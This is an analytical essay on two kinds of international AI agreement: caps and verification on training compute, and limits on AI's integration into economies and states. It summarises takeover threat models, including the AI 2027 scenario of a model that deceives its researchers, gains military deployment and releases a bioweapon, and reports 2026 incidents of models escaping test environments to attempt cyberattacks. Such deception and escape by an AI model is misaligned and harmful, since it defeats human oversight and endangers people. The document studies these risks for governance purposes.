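# International agreements on AI compute and on AI's integration into economies and states

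## Two threats and the agreements each would need

Governments could make two quite different kinds of international agreement about artificial intelligence (AI). A compute agreement would limit or monitor the chips and calculations that developers use to build or run AI systems, or the capabilities that result. An integration agreement would limit or shape how far economies, governments and armed forces rely on AI. (That idea has no established name, so the label is one of convenience.)

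The case for a compute agreement rests mostly on the risk of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humans, usually fairly suddenly. The case for an integration agreement rests on the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces humans in the economy, culture and states, and humans lose influence over them without any seizure of power.

Scientific documents often call both threats "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively ceding it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control, and its chapter on the subject deals almost entirely with the active kind. The distinction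 matters a great deal for drafting a treaty because it determines what the treaty could forbid, even though people end up without control either way.

### A system that defects

A model is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. Ordinary training can produce misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. Takeover scenarios start from a similar error in a system capable enough to hide it.

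The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research, and its models develop long-term goals that nobody intended. Researchers find that the AI has lied to them about work that might have exposed it. But China is only months behind, and in one of the two endings the company continues anyway. The US government, impressed by the system's test results, deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI keeps citing the race with China as a reason to deploy it more widely. The country follows its advice to build robots quickly. Once there are enough of them, the AI releases a bioweapon and kills everyone.

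People in this story hand over power willingly until the last step. It is still a takeover because the system receiving the power has been deceiving them. In the other ending, the company slows down, outside researchers join the work, and they catch the misalignment in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such an outcome: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A compute agreement addresses the first condition. If nobody builds a system that could outmanoeuvre its overseers, it matters less whether anyone knows how to give AI systems the right goals.

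It is hard to say how close AI systems are to having these capabilities. The same report, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that they could not yet pose this risk, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That reason has quickly weakened, since the evaluation group METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, estimated that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In mid-2026, the *Singapore Consensus* still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but noted growing evidence for each component ability.

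### What a compute agreement takes hold of

Developers make a model by training it. They feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the "weights") whenever the model makes a mistake. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months. Developers then train the model further for particular uses.

Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing a program or taking the next step in a task. One training run can support any amount of inference. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power for each use than older models did.

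AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can do this, which is the main reason to use chips as a point of control.

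A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed which the run actually achieves, and the time in seconds. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running for thirty days at 40 per cent of full speed come to

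10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of a single H100 chip. A limit in FLOP appeals to negotiators because an outsider can in principle count chips and hours without seeing the model. A capability threshold, a rule that applies once a model can do certain things, tracks the danger more directly, but somebody has to test the model to know whether the rule applies.

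Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. (AI engineers also use the word to mean showing that a system meets its specification.) States rarely want to open their most valuable data centres to rivals. The research priorities in the *Singapore Consensus* therefore include hardware mechanisms that would let companies, or even states, prove they are honouring a commitment without exposing proprietary information.

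Compute is already an imperfect guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent improvements had come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size. It also describes distillation, in which developers cheaply train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads frontier capabilities to smaller models.

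### Institutions that stop needing people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, outlined the other threat in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked him to assume that researchers make big breakthroughs in alignment around 2028, so that AI systems faithfully pursue the goals of whoever operates them.

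Companies then automate, because AI is faster, cheaper and more reliable. Eventually a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate looks reckless. Investors see better returns in machines than in educating people. Most citizens live on a state income, and since lobbying is the only way to increase it, many become almost full-time activists. Governments find this destabilising, and those that keep their citizens away from power do better. The public has AI too, but probably a restricted civilian version that won't help anyone organise an effective protest.

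In this scenario, no AI has disobeyed anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that the AIs need not be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Testing models for hidden aims, the natural precaution against takeover, would therefore find nothing here. The harm comes from the combined effect of companies and ministries each responding sensibly to their own incentives.

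*Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Duvenaud (2025), gives the fullest argument for taking this seriously. It first circulated in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a version later that year. The paper starts by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems depend on human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

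A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives its population some leverage even where elections are weak, because people can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. As Duvenaud put it in the 80,000 Hours interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI does the work, taxes on AI profits fund the government and machines do the fighting, people lose that leverage. Their votes also lose force, because a government that doesn't need its citizens risks less by ignoring them.

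The drift might not correct itself, for two further reasons. First, some incentives already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than human staff. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know to be poor. Giving every producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change what the market rewards. Second, the systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so a state that tries to protect employment faces opponents whom automation has made rich. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to influence outcomes or command meaningful resources, conceivably not even enough to stay alive.

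The premise that economies are ceasing to need people is still mostly a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment, although several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Mowshowitz, who thinks the conclusion is if anything too mild, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He gives more weight to the fact that rulers have so far needed people to do the work.

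Ownership is a harder problem for the argument. Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen read the paper on the assumption that humans will own, and so control, every AI. If that assumption holds, the likely result is a small class of very powerful owners. That would be bad for most people, but humans would still be in control. Mowshowitz answers that owners who insist on directing their systems will lose to owners who let theirs run without direction. This answer seems incomplete, because most shareholders today direct nothing and still collect the profits. If Cowen's assumption is right, an integration agreement might still have a purpose, but it would deal with how power is distributed among people.

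The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organising, striking or changing their minds, which is not how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps set off by the anticipation of advanced AI alone, and futures that branch or reverse. His objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. Political support for an integration agreement would presumably come from this kind of backlash, although a backlash in one country does not bind its competitors.

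Duvenaud thinks the biggest reason for hope is that well-aligned AI would warn people of what was happening and help them coordinate against it. But he notes that many people saw the First World War coming, and that their efforts to prevent it arguably made the problem worse. He also worries that governments may not allow citizens to have AI that acts fully in their interest. He does not claim to know whether AI's help would overcome these obstacles.

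### Remedies, and why most of them cross borders

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure how much influence people have already lost. The second is to limit the influence of AI through rules that require human oversight of key decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates, and cultural norms against systems that are too autonomous. The third is to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. The fourth is basic research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems answerable to human values, whereas present methods deal with one AI system at a time.

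An integration agreement would be built from the limits on AI influence. Kulveit and colleagues state that these limits depend on international coordination, and regard them as mostly stopgaps that allow time for the other remedies. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, or even an attractive picture of success.

Mowshowitz finds problems with each of the limits. A tax on AI income requires separating it from human income, which becomes difficult once people work under AI direction. A ban on AI systems owning property would encourage them to recruit human front men. Human oversight achieves little if overseers do not understand the decisions and risk being replaced for slowing things down. Norms restrain only people, who have incentives to violate them. He would still try the tax. More broadly, he argues that anyone who doubts that states can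 coordinate to pause AI development should doubt even more that they can coordinate to restrain its use.

### The two agreements side by side

The entries in this first comparison of the two kinds of agreement are conjectures, and each needs testing against the details of actual proposals.

| Question | Compute agreement | Integration agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited? | Chips, the FLOP of training runs, or what models can do | How much work, government and armed force countries hand to AI |
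| Who must join? | The few states that make advanced chips or host large data centres | Most countries whose economies or armed forces compete with one another |
| What counts as a breach? | A secret or oversized training run, an undeclared stock of chips, a model above a capability threshold | Replacing people beyond an agreed line, or keeping them in post with nothing left to decide |
| How visible is a breach? | Fairly visible while dangerous training needs large sites, less so if it shrinks | Adoption is often public, but real human control is hard to observe |
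| How fast does harm follow? | Perhaps within months of a single breach | Over years, through many small steps |
| How long must the rule last? | Until developers can show that more powerful systems are safe | Perhaps for as long as AI outperforms people |

The row on breaches probably shows the sharpest contrast. An illegal training run happens at a particular place and time, while the typical violation of an integration agreement might be a habit. For example, a human control requirement says that a person must make, or be able to stop, a given kind of decision. An official who approves whatever the system recommends complies on paper, so an inspector could confirm that a person holds the role and still miss the violation. There is some evidence that people slip into this habit easily. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,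 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

The two agreements would need different members because the incentives to cheat differ. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), governments sign agreements to slow automation, but the agreements fail because any country that defects captures its neighbours' markets. A compute agreement would also involve rivalry, but among fewer parties.

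The word "gradual" can mislead about speed. Mowshowitz expects the process to take years, but not many, and cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate of five to ten. The threats in the two columns may also be stages of one process. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks people's hold on the state will most likely weaken slowly, perhaps until much of the military runs on AI, before something quick happens, such as a coup. AI 2027 describes a similar sequence, with broad deployment before the strike. If that is right, limits on AI in government and the armed forces would also help prevent a takeover.

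The greatest weakness of an integration agreement may be how long it would have to last. A compute agreement could end, at least on paper, once AI can be reliably aligned, though the draft that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025 allows for a delay of potentially decades. Reliable alignment would not end the need for an integration agreement, because gradual disempowerment can happen even with aligned systems. Countries would also give up more by obeying the agreement each time AI improved, because the gap between what they could automate and what the agreement permits would widen.

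## How a limit on training compute would work

The fullest draft of a compute agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined for the treaty as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the articles restrict what leads towards it, namely large training runs, large collections of chips, and research that would make either unnecessary. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, for negotiators to revise.

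### Three bands of training

Developers could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. They would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and they could not carry out larger ones.

To get permission for a run, the developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the run's total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods from an official whitelist, so an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

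Existing models complicate a limit on training compute. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many, so no treaty could recall those. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but would cap any further training of them at 10²³ FLOP. Much of the limit's effect would depend on this lower cap, because later training stages have become a large source of improvement.

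Under the draft, the compute count is either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This prevents a developer from lowering its count by treating an 8-bit operation, which is less precise but faster, as half a 16-bit one. The technical body could exempt work on self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, even if it uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Arms control offers precedents for a cap below what the parties already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. However, published AI models cannot be eliminated the way warships can, because copies survive.

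### Sixteen chips and two years

The draft also restricts hardware, because a ban on large training runs would be hard to enforce if anyone could collect chips in private. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Each country would have 120 days to find such groups, register them and move them if necessary. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the declared site, and the agreement's governing council could limit how many chips factories make each year.

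The number 16 comes partly from a calculation about time. Scher and colleagues assume that a chip calculates with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and that it achieves half of its full speed. It then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. To reach the ban, sixteen chips need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. The same sum gives the other entries here:

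| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Someone with sixteen hidden chips could reach the monitored band within a week, but reaching the banned level would take much longer. A lawful site with 10,000 chips could reach the banned level in little more than a day. Occasional visits would not reliably catch this, so someone would have to monitor the chips' activity continuously.

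Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would reach the cap in less than two weeks.

### Two governments in charge

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it do what it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is to comply and accept inspections without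 being a party.

A country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If those measures fail, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A country that takes such action must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to treat the action as aggression. The commentary cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

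These procedures would work best against small countries. The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could presumably each block a finding that it was in breach, or an inspection of a suspected site. To hold the other to the agreement, each would have to rely on its own intelligence service and the threat of force against another nuclear power. The draft does give both governments all the information that the technical body collects, so that each can judge for itself.

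To leave the agreement, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

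Two rivals are unlikely to sign all this at once, so the draft's appendix describes one possible path in stages. The governments would start with a joint declaration and some sharing of information, then give each other notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them only after that. Arms control has usually developed this way, but a gradual approach conflicts with Scher and colleagues' warning that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes monitoring harder.

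The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

### Why a fixed cap ages

Developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP can produce what once took

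C × gᵗ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6, after placing many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same tasks. After two years under a fixed cap, a developer could match a model that once took 9 times the capped amount of compute if g is 3, or 36 times if g is 6.

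Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual gains from better algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability to just over a quarter of the previous year's.

The draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP looks low beside today's frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a figure 100 times the cap. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. If research kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, developers would close the hundredfold gap in about 2.6 years without exceeding the cap. With a threefold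 annual reduction, they would need about 4.2 years.

The disclosure worried some supporters of compute agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Some plans would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. If the frontier needs less compute than people thought, unwatched clusters may soon be big enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more. The correction is fair, but even if the strongest models took three times 10²⁶ FLOP, sixfold annual progress would make up the difference in about seven months.

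Thresholds in existing laws become outdated in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Regulators could keep lowering the cap. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal to review it at a yearly meeting in Geneva and another to revise it every couple of months. But to hold capability constant against sixfold gains, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could do that much training in under four days. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall too, eventually far enough to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher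 and colleagues doubt that monitoring those computers would be possible, and they think it shouldn't be done.

The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Applied work such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal. The restrictions are partly a response to average trends in efficiency, but a single discovery could also undermine the cap with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own.

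Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if private citizens produced it. American courts never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. Critics may also fear a government that tracks researchers and controls all large computers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence.

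The ban also depends on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to interview them and keep track of their jobs. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If they are even roughly right, a government that watched only researchers would miss a growing share of the research, so it would also have to watch what the models do.

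### What else could trigger the rules

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can only test for a capability threshold on a model that is at least partly trained, so they may not find out that a model will cross the threshold until it already has.

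The tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would like conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI could make such a weapon.

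Better models have not made the testing easier, as Kinniment and colleagues noted in METR's November 2026 update.

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a trigger that falls between compute and capability. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how poorly it does so. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures.

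Loss would go out of date more slowly than FLOP as a trigger, because better algorithms lower it just as more chips do. But it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would need to make up for its drawbacks.

Governments could also act on how much AI research AI systems perform. That is one of three quantities that Anthropic proposes to publish, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the numbers. The triggers have different gaps:

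| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Large runs, before they start | Small efficient runs, distilled models, and gains from more computing at the time of use |
| Tested capability | A dangerous model, however cheaply somebody trained it | Abilities that testers fail to bring out, and models that nobody submits |
| Loss in the first stage of training | Better base models, whether chips or algorithms improved them | Whatever reinforcement learning adds |
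| Share of AI research done by AI | The approach of AI that builds better AI | Dangers that have nothing to do with AI research |

Only the compute trigger works before a model exists, which is a strong reason to keep it in an agreement meant to prevent such a model from being built. But it also produces false alarms, since a large training run may be harmless. The obvious compromise is to use compute to select which projects to examine, then decide what happens to them based on tests.

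### A treaty that pauses on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues propose this compromise as a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A project that crosses the compute threshold could continue, but under audit. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would also examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and risk management.

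The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models. Unlike several other proposals, it makes no exception for a joint international laboratory to train models too dangerous for anyone else to train.

Scholefield and colleagues do not set a specific threshold. The international proposals they review range from 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen chips reach in about 17 hours, to 10²⁵. The number matters less here than in the MIRI draft, because a developer caught by a threshold that is too low has to undergo an audit but does not lose the whole project.

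For the same reason, the conditional treaty should be easier to sign. It would let frontier training continue until an institute objects, whereas the MIRI draft would stop it when the agreement takes effect.

A drawback of this design is that it relies heavily on tests. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Much would depend on who runs the institutes. If they apply the standard strictly, it might turn the treaty into a ban, since current tests cannot establish that a very capable model is safe. If they accept weaker evidence, the treaty could become a formality.

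The problem is worse if an institute gets deep access only to models from its own country, because the institutes would then have to accept one another's results. China and the United States would each rely on the other's officials to stop that country's companies. Scholefield and colleagues would add inspections to the audits, perhaps by an international body, but leave each state responsible for enforcing a pause.

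### Why Washington and Beijing might refuse

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign the MIRI draft. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home whenever it chooses. It also argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

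The argument about the United States seems incomplete, because a treaty might restrain a Chinese laboratory and American law cannot. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The country's lead better explains American reluctance. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

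The point about Chinese secrecy is stronger, but how strong depends on the kind of agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could demand copies of models trained in the middle band, although other governments would not receive them. A country that trained nothing in that band would have no new models to hand over, and inspectors would mainly need to know what its chips were doing. The conditional treaty requires auditors to look inside the most valuable models. So although the conditional treaty is milder and burdens developers less, it may require China to reveal more of what it most wants to keep secret.

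Chinese commentators also object that a slowdown would help the United States stay ahead of China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who regard both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares the proposal to a famous banquet in Chinese history at which the host planned to kill his guest. The commentary predicts that American industry standards for testing models and monitoring compute would become the international rules and limit how far China could catch up. It also expects that if China declined, others would accuse it of refusing responsibility for safety.

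Each government can thus see the same cap as favoring the other. The MIRI draft gives both some grounds for this. It would stop the United States from extending its lead, but it would also leave the current lead in place, because each country would keep its existing models and chips, and the American ones are better and more numerous.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development. The United States would then give up the throttling in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. This would give China a reason to sign even if it cared little about AI takeover.

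The threat has to be believable, though. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a conflict in American policy between striking deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and predicts something in between. A government that keeps relaxing its controls in exchange for other favours has less to trade for a slowdown. But strict enforcement would strengthen the Chinese suspicion that the whole subject is a pretext for containment.

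Other countries are easier to attract, at least in theory. Chatham House observes that many governments care more about access to AI than about restraining it. The MIRI draft uses access as an incentive to join. Normally only members could buy AI chips, and the agreement could later bar non-members from renting chips or using models remotely. Scholefield and colleagues also favour trade as an incentive, citing research which found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

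For the two leading powers, the replies from supporters of a cap depend on the claim that anyone who builds superintelligence is likely to lose control of it. If that is true, winning the race is worth nothing and cheating on the cap is self-destructive. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade a government, and that leaders will sign once they understand the danger. They add that a halt would also help with other problems, including mass unemployment. But a leader who thinks the risk is 1 per cent, or who expects a rival to win the race safely, could still refuse, and better treaty language would not change that leader's mind.

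Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than coordinating. A mild version of such a crisis came in the summer of 2026. Salib and Goldstein describe several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Calls for a slowdown followed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, and its full title adds that they shouldn't be counted out. Yet Johnson rejected a moratorium that same month. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that urged Washington to raise the subject with Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed a coordinated slowdown but neither had formally paused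 anything.

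## How compliance with a compute limit could be checked

A government that accepts a cap on training compute will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it. Most of that evidence would have to come from the chips, which are expensive, hard to make, and hard to hide in the numbers a large training run needs.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make the memory. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record nearly every new chip, and the parties could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

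Large groups of chips are easy to notice. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million. They draw roughly 10 megawatts continuously and need cooling equipment that is unusual for the building's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a site this big if nobody has tried to conceal it. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that sellers can refuse to supply chips. Algorithms and finished models, by contrast, take up almost no space, and anyone who has them can copy them.

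Without any treaty, the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could account for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. Those chips would make up about 5 per cent of the total, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large buildings.

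An agreement would probably start with a census of chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building it from chipmakers' sales records, then keeping a register of chips, data centres, chip factories and the most important manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would check randomly chosen entries in person to confirm that the registered owner still had the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

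Servers could check roughly where a chip is by timing its answers. A server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers after t milliseconds can be at most 150 × t kilometres away. An answer after 10 milliseconds places it within 1,500 kilometres, and servers in other cities narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. How far the result can be trusted depends on how well the chip's key is protected.

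Ansari notes that current export controls assume somebody can tell where a chip goes after its sale and what it is used for there, but provide no means of finding out. New American restrictions, described in Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026), are meant to stop China from using American chips through data centres abroad. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), American officials had by then spent about two years investigating whether foreign companies were diverting Nvidia chips to China. A register with random inspections would make such checks routine.

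If every new chip is registered immediately, the search for unregistered chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. But that search is the first part of the system to fail as caps fall. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can follow new chips and watch registered ones almost equally well whatever the threshold, and can cut the power to a known site as a last resort. A lower threshold, however, means that smaller hidden groups of chips matter, and far more buildings could hold one. The need to keep lowering a cap as algorithms improve is therefore a problem for verification as well as for negotiation.

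### Declared and undeclared computing

Locating a chip does not reveal what it is calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of how to find that out. It adapts the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which starts with each party's own declaration and then tests whether it is correct and complete.

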